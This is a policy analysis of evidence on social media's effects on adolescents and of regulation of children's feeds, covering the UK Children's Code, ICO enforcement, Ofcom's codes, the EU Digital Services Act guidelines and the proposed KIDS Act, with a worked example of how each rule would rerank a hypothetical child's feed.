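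Fegert and Melchior cite evidence that self-harm content can lead to imitation. They also note that teenagers post about self-harm to find support or a sense of belonging. The replies may help them or reinforce the behaviour. A filter that removes every mention of self-harm would therefore also remove some of the help.

The causal link is easier to establish for unwanted contact, because it happens on the service itself. In an internal survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the service in the previous week. It is unclear how many of the senders found the child through a recommendation and how many by searching or through a shared group.

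### Benefits

In Bradford, 77% of pupils said social media connected them with friends, 54% said they learned new things there, and 56.6% reported none of the negative experiences on the researchers' list. Haidt and Rausch cite a 2024 survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center, in which 52% of teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted or supported through hard times.

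The benefits may be much larger for some isolated teenagers. Fegert and Melchior report that LGBTIQ+ adolescents use online spaces to explore their identity and look for support without the risks of doing so in person, and that children with disabilities may find it easier to express themselves online. They add that in-person support may work better. That is a good reason to provide it, but some teenagers, such as those in small towns, may not have any.

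The panel found much more evidence of negative associations than of positive effects. Some of that imbalance probably comes from what researchers have chosen to study.

### Haidt and the sceptics

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, is the best-known advocate of the view that social media has caused widespread harm. He and Zachary Rausch make two separate claims: that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents today, and that its spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in teenage mental illness that followed. They say openly that they are making the case for the prosecution.

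Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, set out the main objection in a 2024 review of Haidt's book in the journal *Nature*. Odgers wrote that researchers had looked for large effects and found a mix of null, small and inconsistent associations. When studies did find a link over time, it was often that teenagers who were already troubled went on to use social media more or differently. Odgers also warned that blaming social media could distract from the real causes of young people's distress.

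Haidt and Rausch reply that the case does not rest on correlations alone. They list seven kinds of evidence, including surveys, companies' internal documents, studies over time, experiments and natural experiments. They also argue that the debate has focused on depression and anxiety and neglected direct harms such as sextortion and cyberbullying, which they believe no researcher disputes. This last argument is persuasive, because a child blackmailed over an intimate photograph has suffered serious harm whatever the average effect on mood.

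Their survey evidence is less conclusive. They asked Americans aged 18 to 27 whether they wished certain products had never existed, and 47% said so of TikTok, 34% of Instagram and 15% of YouTube. They also cite a study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in which students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but would have paid to leave if most of their fellow students left too. This is good evidence that many young people feel stuck, but weaker evidence about mental illness, since respondents have heard the public debate and can't know how their lives would have gone without the app.

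Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, has focused on how experts select evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports by scientific organisations. The reports cited similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources, and they reached different conclusions. A long list of supporting studies, on either side, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears unless the writers explain how they chose the studies.

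Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist often grouped with the sceptics, co-wrote the Bradford survey, which found an association but no strong evidence of cause. She also co-leads the IRL Trial, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. The trial involves 4,000 teenagers and is worth running only if the question is still open.

*World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) presents both sides in consecutive chapters, and its international data partly support each. Haidt and Rausch point to the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, in which life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. The report's editors observe in the *Executive summary* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) that outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness has not declined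 relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. These findings use different age groups, periods and comparisons, so both can be true. The Happier Lives Institute's review of the report, *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), adds that heavier social media use in the United States explains only a small part of its difference from the United Kingdom.

Other influences may matter more. CommBox's summary of the findings, *World Happiness Report 2026*, compares the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from the lowest to the highest sense of belonging at school with the gain associated with moving from heavy to light social media use. The gain associated with belonging was four times as large for girls in the UK and Ireland, and six times as large in the global sample. These are correlations too, and a smaller effect of feeds could still matter even if schools had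 a large one.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which mistake would be worse. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which the side with the more probable case wins. They argue that if they are wrong, children merely wait a few years for an account, but if the sceptics are wrong, millions suffer avoidable harm. For a teenager whose only supportive friends are online, though, waiting a few years is a substantial loss. The argument works better for milder measures. Turning off autoplay for a 13-year-old does very little harm if it later proves useless, so it needs less evidence than barring the same child from the service.

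### The paediatricians and the European panel

The American Academy of Pediatrics published a policy statement and a technical report in the February 2026 issue of its journal *Pediatrics*, replacing its earlier media guidance. In the policy statement, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents*, Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and colleagues conclude that digital products can support learning and well-being when companies design them around children's needs. Products designed for engagement and sales often encourage prolonged use, which can displace sleep and physical activity and contribute to poor outcomes. The technical report, which has the same title, reviews mainly American evidence and treats screen time as the "tip of the iceberg" of children's experience with devices.

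The academy therefore moved away from time limits as the main remedy. In *Connecting policy to practice*, a guide to the new policy, Radesky explains that features encouraging endless scrolling can interfere with sleep, which then affects mood and attention. 5Rights Foundation's *Paediatricians press for age-appropriate design* lists the academy's requests to companies, including autoplay off by default, no targeted advertising to minors and an option to turn off algorithmic feeds. The academy's reasoning about sleep is well supported, but its case against particular features depends more on how they work than on trials of switching them off.

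The European Commission's panel reported in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the psychiatrist Jörg Fegert and the epidemiologist Maria Melchior, took sole responsibility for the recommendations. They write that much of the evidence of harm is correlational, "allowing no causal conclusions", but that it is strong enough to justify protective action. They describe a relationship in both directions, in which social media may cause mental health problems and may also worsen existing ones. They say that medical evidence does not support the popular claim that social media causes "brain rot", and that there is no strong evidence linking overall screen time to short-sightedness.

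They therefore argue for precaution, saying that companies should have to show that their services are safe and that children under 13 should have only restricted access until companies do so. In ICT&amp;health's *Children under 13 aren't ready to go online alone*, Melchior explains that the panel based the age on stages of child development rather than a single study.

The co-chairs are less careful in their preface, where they state as fact that recommendation systems intensify social comparison among 10- to 12-year-olds and that addictive features heighten symptoms of depression and anxiety. Their own chapter on the evidence establishes neither claim. Legislators can reasonably act on suspected harm, but they should know that it is unproven.

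### Is the recommender to blame?

Nearly all the studies above measure or restrict time on social media. An hour on Instagram may include recommended videos, messages from friends, cruel comments and advertisements, and it may also delay sleep. If a teenager feels better after giving up the app, any of these could be the reason. The IRL Trial will have the same limitation, because its app caps the time pupils spend but doesn't change the feed.

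Some evidence does suggest that feeds contribute to harm. Fegert and Melchior cite research that associated browsing and scrolling with more depressive symptoms and loneliness, and posting and messaging with greater well-being, although the findings are mixed. Haidt and Rausch quote a court filing by Nebraska's attorney general on TikTok's internal research. According to the filing, every participant in one study found it harder to manage their time on TikTok than on other platforms. The attorney general was suing TikTok and had reason to choose the most damaging passages, but one would expect this result from a feed ranked partly by predicted watch time.

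Other evidence weighs against the feed as the cause. Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, after the site had reached the colleges that Braghieri and colleagues studied, so a ranked feed is unlikely to explain the harm they found. In the JAMA study, the largest difference in anxiety and depression-type symptoms was among children with highly addictive use of video games, which mostly have no feed. YouTube relies on recommendations as heavily as almost any service, yet far fewer young adults regret its existence than regret TikTok's. The content a system recommends and the rest of the app may matter more than whether the app has a recommender.

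An experiment could settle much of this, and Meta has already cooperated in one on adults. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the services. The researchers were studying political attitudes and found no significant effect on them.

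A version for teenagers would randomly assign consenting participants to one of four groups: the usual feed, a non-personalised feed, the usual feed with a daily time limit, or a non-personalised feed with the same limit. Everyone would keep the same app and friends. If the non-personalised feed improved sleep and mood only without a time limit, the recommender would probably be doing harm by keeping teenagers on the app longer. If it helped even when both groups spent the same time on the app, the selection of posts would be the more likely cause of harm. Further groups could test one feature at a time, such as a personalised feed that ignores watch time.

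The trial would need to last months, record what each participant saw, and include enough teenagers with existing depression or eating disorders to estimate the effect on them separately. Estimating that separate effect would take far more participants than a study of average mood. The trial would also need clinicians ready to step in when a participant's answers suggested a risk of suicide, and a company willing to let outsiders publish the results.

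## What does an age-appropriate design code require?

In 2018 the UK Parliament ordered the country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to write an age-appropriate design code. The code, often called the Children's Code, took effect on 2 September 2020, and companies had until 2 September 2021 to conform. Several countries have since borrowed from it.

The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the text of the code, explains what the UK GDPR requires when the user is a child. The UK GDPR is Britain's general law on personal data, and it requires companies to use data lawfully, fairly and transparently. The code is not itself a law, and the ICO cannot fine a company just for departing from it. But the ICO and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, so a company that ignores it will struggle to show that it has obeyed the law. Serious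 breaches of the UK GDPR carry fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Services "likely to be accessed" by children

The code applies to online services that people under 18 in the UK are likely to access, whether or not the company intended them for children. Parliament chose this wording because laws elsewhere had covered only services designed for children and missed many others that children used. A football video app with no child-friendly branding is within the code if many teenagers use it. The code does not cover online counselling, scheduled broadcasts or websites that only describe a shop.

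The ICO interprets "likely" as more probable than not. A company has to consider how much its service appeals to children and how well it keeps them out. An adult-only service can stay outside the code by preventing children's access, but the ICO warns in its later guidance, *Likely to be accessed by children*, that under-18s may use such a service even if it isn't aimed at them.

The code does not say how many children make up a "significant number". The ICO admitted in its assessment of the later guidance that companies were using this gap to claim they were out of scope, which put the code's success at risk. It considered numerical thresholds but did not adopt one. A number would be easier to apply, but a company that never checks ages would have no reliable count to compare with it.

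### The 15 standards

A company must meet every standard that is relevant to its service. They fall roughly into five groups.

| Purpose | Standards |
|---|---|
| Considering children before launch | Best interests of the child; impact assessments; age-appropriate application |
| Limiting the use of children's data | Detrimental use; data minimisation; data sharing; geolocation; profiling |
| Protecting children's choices | Default settings; nudge techniques |
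| Informing children and keeping promises to them | Transparency; policies and community standards; parental controls; online tools |
| Covering physical products | Connected toys and devices |

The best-interests standard comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions about children, though not necessarily the only one. One child's interests can conflict with another's, and a company may still pursue profit, but the ICO thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. The convention also protects play, friendship, access to information and a growing child's independence, so a company that eliminated risk by removing every useful feature would have trouble meeting the standard.

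Companies apply this principle mainly through a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what a service does with personal data, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Any service the code covers needs one before launch and again before a significant change. Besides data leaks, the analysis has to consider harms the code lists, such as grooming, bullying, compulsive use, excessive screen time and lost sleep. A harm can count as high risk because it is likely or because it would be severe. If the company cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Publishing the assessment is good practice but optional, so outsiders often cannot see how a company reasoned.

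Settings must be "high privacy" by default. Unless the child changes them, other users cannot see the child's data, and the company uses only the data it needs to run the service. The company can use a different default only if it has a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. It does not have to offer a privacy setting for data that the core service needs to work, but the ICO says it will look closely at claims that a feature is "core".

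Options that rely on profiling must also be off by default, with the same exceptions. For instance, a company could justify leaving profiling on to provide subtitles for a deaf child. It must offer a separate switch for each purpose, so a child who wants video recommendations does not have to accept targeted advertising as well. If the child turns recommendations on, the company must have safeguards against harmful content, such as labelling videos, using human moderators and testing its algorithms. It bears more responsibility for a video it recommends than for one the child searches for, because it used the child's data to choose the recommended video. A company that cannot provide adequate safeguards must not offer this kind of profiling to children.

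Nudge techniques are designs that steer a user towards the choice the company prefers, such as a large green "yes" beside a small "no", or a privacy option that takes six clicks when the alternative takes one. The code rules out nudges that lead children to give up data or weaken their privacy, and nudges that might lead them to lie about their age, such as a pre-selected older age range. It allows nudges towards privacy or taking a break. The ICO suggests simple rules and parental help for younger children, and clear explanations that let older teenagers decide for themselves.

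Geolocation has its own standard because a stranger can use a child's location to find them. Location options are off by default, and the app must show an obvious sign when tracking is active. Any option that lets other people see the child's location must turn itself off at the end of each session. A map app may track a child's location on the way to a destination, but it must stop when the child arrives.

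### A video app writes its assessment

A hypothetical video app popular with 14-year-olds has a personalised feed, public profiles and a map of nearby users, and it earns money from advertising.

The team first describes how the app uses data. The app records how long each child watches, infers interests from that and passes viewing histories to an advertising partner. The team must also state its commercial interest, which is that longer sessions sell more advertisements. It then consults teenagers and parents, and learns that several teenagers had not realised strangers could see them on the map.

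The team next checks whether each use of data is necessary. The app does not need a child's location to play a video, or a watch history to show posts from accounts the child follows. The team then rates the risks. A stranger is unlikely to track down any particular child through the map, but the harm could be terrible, so the risk is high. A run of extreme-diet videos is more likely and would affect some children much more than others, so the team rates that risk high too.

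The measures it adopts might look like this:

| Standard | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Notifications at any hour | None at night |
| Impact assessment | New ranking formula goes live untested | Launch waits for tests on 14-year-olds' accounts |
| Age-appropriate application | A typed date of birth unlocks adult settings | Everyone starts with child settings until the app has better evidence of age |
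| Transparency | One long privacy policy | A short explanation when the child turns on a feature |
| Detrimental use | Autoplay picks the next video from the child's history | Playback stops until the child chooses |
| Policies and community standards | Moderators act on banned diet videos only after complaints | The app screens videos before recommending them |
| Default settings | Public profile | Private profile |
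| Data minimisation | App copies the phone's contacts at sign-up | App reads contacts only while the child searches for friends |
| Data sharing | Advertising partner receives viewing history | Partner receives nothing |
| Geolocation | Map on | Map off, and off again after each session |
| Parental controls | Parents can monitor viewing secretly | An icon lights up during monitoring |
| Profiling | Feed ranked by predicted watch time | Feed of followed accounts, with recommendations as an option |
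| Nudge techniques | Large "yes" to personalisation, small "no" | Two equal buttons |
| Online tools | Complaints form on a website | Buttons in the app to report a problem or delete data |

The standard on connected toys does not apply. The team records its decisions, and the company's data protection officer, if it has one, gives independent advice before anyone signs them off.

The company would probably object most to the limits on profiling. It could argue that the personalised feed is the service and that nothing worth having would remain without it. That argument is difficult to make under the code, which treats profiling as essential only if no service would be left after turning it off. An app that shows videos from followed accounts is still a video app. On a plain reading, a 14-year-old's feed should therefore start without profiling. But in 2025, more than three years after the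 deadline to conform, the Molly Rose Foundation's test accounts, registered to a 15-year-old, received closely personalised feeds.

### Enforcement

The ICO's best-known penalty for misuse of children's data is the £12.7 million fine it imposed on TikTok in April 2023. The penalty notice covers May 2018 to July 2020, before the code took effect, though articles about the code often cite the fine. According to Research Live's *ICO fines TikTok £12.7m over children's data*, TikTok let up to 1.4 million children under 13 use the service in 2020, against its own rules and without their parents' consent, and did not do enough to find and remove them.

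TikTok appealed, arguing that it processed the data for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes. British law gives such processing extra protection, and the ICO would have needed a court's approval before imposing a fine. The First-tier Tribunal ruled for the ICO in 2025, and the Upper Tribunal did the same in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026). According to MLex's *TikTok loses preliminary appeal over £12.7m UK child-privacy fine* (2026), the judges held that merely helping such material to circulate was not enough to qualify. If TikTok had won, most platforms that carry users' videos could have tried the same defence.

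TikTok dropped its appeal in September 2026 and agreed to pay the fine, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). The company still disagreed with the decision, which it said did not reflect its current safeguards.

In March 2025 the regulator opened three more investigations, which it described in *Investigations announced into how social media and video sharing platforms* (2025). Two concerned age checks at the discussion site Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur, and both led to fines in February 2026. SCL's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for children's privacy failures* reports that Imgur's owner, MediaLab, had no age checks, no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13 and no impact assessment. The regulator fined MediaLab £247,590.

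The ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million. In *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*, Wraight (2026) reports that the company banned children under 13 but had no reliable way to keep them out. It also had no impact assessment covering children before January 2025, although it admitted users from the age of 13. Reddit withdrew its appeal in December 2026, three months before the hearing. In *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*, Smalley (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company still disagreed with the decision.

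The third investigation, into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos, matters most for feeds. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, told the BBC that the inquiry would consider whether TikTok's practices could lead children to spend "more time than is healthy" on the service (*TikTok investigated over use of children's data*). TikTok replied that strict measures protected teenagers' privacy and safety. In December 2025 the ICO also asked Meta how Instagram's recommender uses children's data, according to its *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026). The ICO appears not to have published any findings from the TikTok inquiry by early December 2026.

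All three fines therefore largely concerned children under 13, and two also concerned missing paperwork. No comparable case has yet tested the code's more distinctive standards, on profiling and nudges. IAPP's *ICO launches investigation into how social platforms use children's personal data* reports that several platforms tightened their default settings without a fine, after the regulator sent them questions in 2024. But a company that doubts the ICO will act has less reason to switch off a profitable feed. Before the 2025 inquiries, the 5Rights Foundation had complained of repeated breaches and called for robust enforcement, and Mondaq's *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* notes that MediaLab's failings dated back to 2021.

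### The duty added in 2025

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put part of the code's approach into the UK GDPR itself. Since 5 February 2026, a company whose service children are likely to access has had to consider three things when it designs safeguards for personal data:

- how it can best protect and support children who use the service
- the fact that children may know less about the risks and about their rights
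- the fact that children's needs change with age

The law calls these "children's higher protection matters". The duty covers the same services as the code, and the ICO's *Data protection by design and by default* advises that companies that already conform to the code are likely to comply with the duty.

The practical change may be modest. A company must take these matters into account and be able to show that it did, but the act does not prescribe any settings. It does give the ICO a firmer legal basis, since a company that never considered children would now be breaching the statute directly. The ICO updated its wider guidance in May 2026 without a consultation, presumably because the new provisions mostly clarify existing requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*.

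### Data rules and duties of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Britain has both a duty of care and an age-appropriate design code. The ICO is examining how TikTok uses teenagers' data. *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* describes an investigation by Ofcom, the communications regulator, into whether TikTok protects children from harmful content.

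The data-based model has an advantage where evidence of harm is uncertain. The ICO had to prove that Reddit had used children's data unlawfully, but not that Reddit had made any child ill. The model's weakness is that some risky features need little or no personal data. An endless feed that shows every user the same videos in the same order could keep a child up until 2 am without profiling anyone. The code restricts autoplay that relies on personal data, but the ICO acknowledges that not all such features rely on it.

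A duty of care can cover an endless feed regardless of what data the feed uses, but the regulator has to establish what harm the company should have foreseen and which precautions were reasonable. The duty of care and the design code overlap in practice, because the code requires companies to assess risks to sleep and well-being and forbids uses of data that are plainly detrimental to children.

### Objections

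Critics have some reason to call the code vague, since "best interests", "compelling reason" and "significant number" are all open to argument. The ICO says the standards have to be flexible because a homework app and a social network need different solutions. That flexibility is reasonable for a privacy notice, which a company can test on children, but less satisfactory for the default feed, where the meaning of "core service" could determine whether millions of teenagers start with a profiled feed. A published decision on a large platform would settle more of these questions than further guidance would.

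Others fear that the code pushes companies to check everyone's age, including adults'. But a company unsure of its users' ages can instead apply the standards to all of them, and the ICO advises against making a passport or similar document the only way to prove age. Reddit argued that it did not ask for users' identities because it was committed to their privacy, according to MKFM's *Reddit fined more than £14m over children's privacy failures*. The fine shows that applying the standards to everyone is not always enough. Private settings for all users would not have given Reddit a lawful basis for using the data of children under 13, and the regulator told the company that a self-declared age is easy to fake. In practice, a service that bans younger children now needs a credible way to detect them.

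Small companies must meet the same standards as large ones, but with far fewer lawyers. The ICO says an assessment need not take long, expects formal consultation mainly from larger organisations and considers a company's size when it enforces the rules. These concessions make compliance easier, but small developers must still judge how much work is enough. Some may stop serving British users rather than comply. Imgur blocked them in September 2025, after the ICO told its owner that it intended to impose a fine.

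### How the model spread

The idea soon spread beyond Britain, partly through the 5Rights Foundation, whose founder, Beeban Kidron, had championed the code in the House of Lords. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the convention, issued General Comment No. 25, authoritative but non-binding guidance on children's rights in the digital environment. The committee went further than the British code on advertising by calling on governments to ban the profiling of children of any age for commercial purposes.

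Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach to Data Processing* the same year. Many large American platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Commission's interpretation of EU data law is unusually influential. The *Fundamentals* set a "floor" of protection for every user, which a company may lower for adults if its age verification is appropriate to the risk. They also state that companies should not avoid their duties by shutting children out.

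Also in 2021, the engineers' association IEEE turned similar principles into a technical standard, IEEE 2089. It sets out processes to follow throughout a product's life, such as recognising that a user may be a child, considering children's needs and offering terms they can understand. The standard is voluntary. A design team can use the same procedure in several countries, but following it does not guarantee compliance with any country's law.

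Two later laws, both from 2025, go well beyond the use of personal data and combine design standards with firmer limits on access. Indonesia's regulation on child protection online requires protective defaults and impact assessments, sorts services by risk, and sets the ages at which children may hold accounts. Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent covers services that children are likely to access and adds rules on parental supervision, age checks and paid loot boxes in games.

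The United States has not ratified the UN convention, and its constitution strongly protects speech. California passed a law much like the British code in 2022 and has been defending it in court ever since. Vermont and Nebraska followed with acts in 2025. Vermont's replaces the broad best-interests principle with a minimum duty of care, under which a company must not use a minor's data, or design its service, in ways that foreseeably cause emotional distress or compulsive use. To define its scope, the act counts a service as likely to be accessed by minors if they make up at least 2% of its regular audience. Nebraska's act focuses more on tools that let minors and parents control contact, time spent and recommendations. The legislatures set start dates of January 2026 for Nebraska's act and January 2027 for Vermont's.

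## What may a child's feed be ranked on, and what must it leave out?

Britain's design code implies that a 14-year-old's feed should have profiling off by default, but the ICO has not yet enforced that against a large platform. More recent rules deal with the feed directly. Some keep harmful content out, some put the child's stated preferences first, some require a parent's permission to personalise the feed, and one bans personalised feeds for under-16s.

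| Approach | Rule | Children covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep harmful content out | Ofcom's Protection of Children Codes (UK) | Under 18 | In force since July 2025 |
| Put stated preferences first | Guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (EU) | Under 18 | Published July 2025; not binding |
| Put stated preferences first | Article 10 of the KIDS Act (EU) | Under 18 | Proposed September 2026 |
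| Ask a parent | SB 976 (California) | Under 18 | Signed September 2024; duty to determine users' ages starts January 2027 |
| Ask a parent | SAFE for Kids Act (New York) | Under 18 | Signed June 2024; starts 180 days after final rules |
| Ban personalised feeds | AB 1709 (California) | Under 16 | Signed September 2026; starts 1 January 2027 |

The example of the invented child, with three possible items for the top of the feed, shows how the approaches differ. A formula that counted likes, comments and watch time gave the extreme-diet video 3.06 points, the football lesson 1.32 and the friend's post 1.00. Suppose the child chose football as a topic when joining and follows the friend, but not the accounts that posted the other two items.

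### Keeping harmful content out

The Online Safety Act 2023 defines three classes of legal content that can harm children. Ofcom's codes, published in April 2025, explain how a service should handle each class in children's recommendation feeds.

| Class | Examples | Treatment in a child's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography; content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Leave it out |
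| Priority content | Bullying, hate, serious violence, dangerous stunts | Make it less prominent |
| Non-designated content | Other content that could seriously harm an appreciable number of children, such as posts that shame body types or promote hopelessness | Make it less prominent |

These measures apply to services that have a recommender system and a medium or high risk of carrying the relevant content. A service should act when content is likely to belong to one of the classes, without waiting for a moderator to decide. Large services should also let children say they don't want to see more of something.

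A company that follows the codes counts as meeting the duties they cover under the act. It can instead use other measures if it can show that they protect children. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The ranking of the invented child's feed depends on how the service classifies the diet video. If the video encourages starvation, it promotes an eating disorder and the service must leave it out. The football lesson then comes first and the friend's post second.

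If the service decides that the video only shames larger bodies, it has to make the video less prominent, but the codes don't specify by how much. Halving the video's score would leave it in first place with 1.53 points. The service would have to cut the score by more than 57% to put the video below the football lesson, and by more than 67% to put it last. If the software misclassifies the video as ordinary fitness advice, the video keeps its full score and stays in first place.

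The codes don't restrict the rest of the ranking formula. A service can still rank by watch time, which is the only reason the football lesson ranks above the friend's post. This benefits the child, who keeps a feed that fits their interests. A filter also works however the harmful item reached the feed, including through a topic the child chose or an account they follow.

The main objection to filters is that they make mistakes. They can miss a great deal, as Meta's screening tools did in its own study of teenagers, and they can also remove too much. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 videos are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It would remove 27 harmful videos and 29 harmless ones. Most of the 29 would be no great loss, but a teenager with an eating disorder might not see another teenager's account of recovering from one, because it uses many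 of the same words and pictures as the harmful videos.

Filters also tend to miss harm that comes from repetition. A single video about cutting out sugar is harmless, and a filter that checks each video separately would pass the fortieth as readily as the first. Ofcom's third class covers some of this material, but a service still has to recognise that the problem is how much of it a child sees.

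### Putting stated preferences first

European Union regulators have addressed ranking more directly. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for minors' privacy, safety and security. The duty exempts most small companies and doesn't mention feeds. The German media researcher Stephan Dreyer considers it very vague, and writes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the EU's expectations became clearer only when the European Commission published guidelines in summer 2025.

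The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) separate implicit from explicit signals, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) says no regulatory framework had done before. The Commission defines implicit signals as those a platform uses to infer preferences, such as viewing time and click-through rates. Explicit signals are feedback and interactions that show what the user wants, such as choosing topics, answering surveys and reporting posts.

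For children's feeds, the Commission says a platform should:

- give priority to explicit signals
- use implicit signals only after assessing whether that is in the child's best interests
- collect no data about what the child does outside the platform
- avoid using so much behavioural data that it captures most of what the child does on the platform
- prevent recommendations that could put a child at risk, particularly through repetition, such as videos about dieting or unrealistic beauty standards
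- let the child reset the feed completely and permanently.

A platform should also ask children about their interests when they join and regularly afterwards, and explain why it recommended each item. If a child taps "show me less", the effect should be quick and lasting.

The Commission is more hesitant to recommend feeds without profiling. The largest platforms must already offer one under Article 38 of the act. In its guidelines, the Commission asks other platforms only to assess whether to offer one, and asks any platform that has one to assess whether to make it the default.

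The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has committed to using them as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform complies with Article 28. National regulators may also draw on them. A platform that follows every recommendation could still breach Article 28, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. The European Parliament has complained that the guidelines lack legal force and need improving, particularly on profiling and engagement-based recommendations.

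To apply the guidelines to the three items, suppose the service adds one point for any item on a topic the child chose or from an account the child follows. A company could keep watch time in the formula if it decides that using it is in the child's best interests, but a more cautious company would drop it.

| Item | Score with watch time | Score without watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-diet video | 3.06 | 0.06 |
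| Football lesson | 2.32 | 1.12 |
| Friend's post | 2.00 | 1.40 |

With watch time in the formula, the diet video still ranks first. The football lesson would overtake it only if the bonus for a chosen topic exceeded 1.74 points. Giving explicit signals "priority" therefore means little unless the amount is specified. The company would have to rely on the separate recommendation about dieting videos, and would again face the difficulties of filtering.

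Without watch time, the diet video falls to last. The friend's post comes first if following someone counts as stating a preference. If it doesn't, the post's score drops to 0.40 and the football lesson comes first.

Watch time can still influence the ranking after it is dropped from the formula, because the model may use a child's viewing history to calculate P(like), its prediction of what the child will like. Commenting on the draft guidelines, KGI asked the Commission to explain how platforms can make predictions from explicit preferences. It also wanted platforms to optimise for long-term value to the user instead of for clicks, likes and saves.

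The Commission has also used the act itself against a feed. In early 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, and it included the recommender system among the features at fault, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*

### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"), which would turn some of the guidelines into law.

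The proposal covers social networks, video-sharing platforms, app stores, online games, gaming platforms, AI companions and general chatbots, and sets some rules for operating system makers. It would apply to any such service available in the EU, wherever the company is based. Dreyer notes that it exempts non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific services, open-source platforms and public authorities' services. Messaging apps also fall outside it, although much of the risk from unwanted contact arises there.

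The protections would apply to every user unless the company had confirmed through age assurance that they were over 18. An adult who declined to prove their age could therefore get a child's feed. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen describes this as reversing the burden of proof, so that platforms must show they are safe by design. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* that large platforms would also have to file audited compliance plans within 30 days.

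The games industry may notice less change than social networks. *EU Kids Act* (Steininger, 2026) points out that the proposal uses PEGI, Europe's existing age-rating system for games, as a benchmark.

Existing regulators would enforce the law. Those responsible for the Digital Services Act would supervise social media, video-sharing and gaming platforms and app stores, and those responsible for the EU's AI Act would supervise chatbots. Galissaire explains that their current powers would extend to the new duties. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can already fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

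None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree on a text, and either can change it. The European Commission has been collecting public comments, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*.

Article 10 contains the rules on feeds. As Rijo describes it, a recommender system must not exploit a minor's vulnerability or attention, and the company must measure its quality, its safety and its effects on mental health. Four more specific duties follow:

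- Stated preferences must have priority and "primary weight".
- Recommendations driven by implicit signals from the child's behaviour must be off by default.
- The system must not use personal data from outside the service.
- The system must not suggest content that puts the child at risk, including through repetition.

The proposal has separate rules on addictive features and on the minimum age for opening an account. Children under 15 could not open their own accounts on most large platforms, so Article 10 would matter most to 15- to 17-year-olds. It would also apply to 13- and 14-year-olds on accounts that a parent sets up.

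In the invented child's feed, the service can't use predictions of likes, comments and watch time that it makes from the child's behaviour. The football lesson gets a point for its topic, the friend's post gets one if a follow counts as a stated preference, and the diet video gets none. The service could show the newer of the first two at the top.

This result is more reliable than the one under the guidelines, because the company no longer decides whether watch time is good for the child. But a default can be changed, so much would depend on who may switch behavioural recommendations back on and how often the app may suggest it.

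Many children will state no real preferences. A 13-year-old in a hurry to join may tap the first three topics on the list or skip the screen. The service then has nothing personal to rank on and must use something else, such as recency, an editor's selection or popularity. Ranking by popularity could still promote the diet video if it holds other users' attention.

Stated preferences also go out of date. A child who chose football at 13 may be bored with it at 15, and watch time would reveal that sooner than a form would. The Commission's recommendation to ask again regularly helps with this. A child also can't ask for a kind of music they have never heard of, so a service could mix in some unfamiliar items that are suitable for any teenager.

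Some stated preferences are harmful. If the child had chosen weight loss as a topic, the diet video would gain the same point as the football lesson. Article 10 deals with this by banning risky suggestions as well as restricting signals, so the feed also needs some kind of filter.

### Asking a parent

In the United States, California and New York have taken a different approach, in which a parent can allow a personalised feed. New York's act is slightly older, but California's start date came first.

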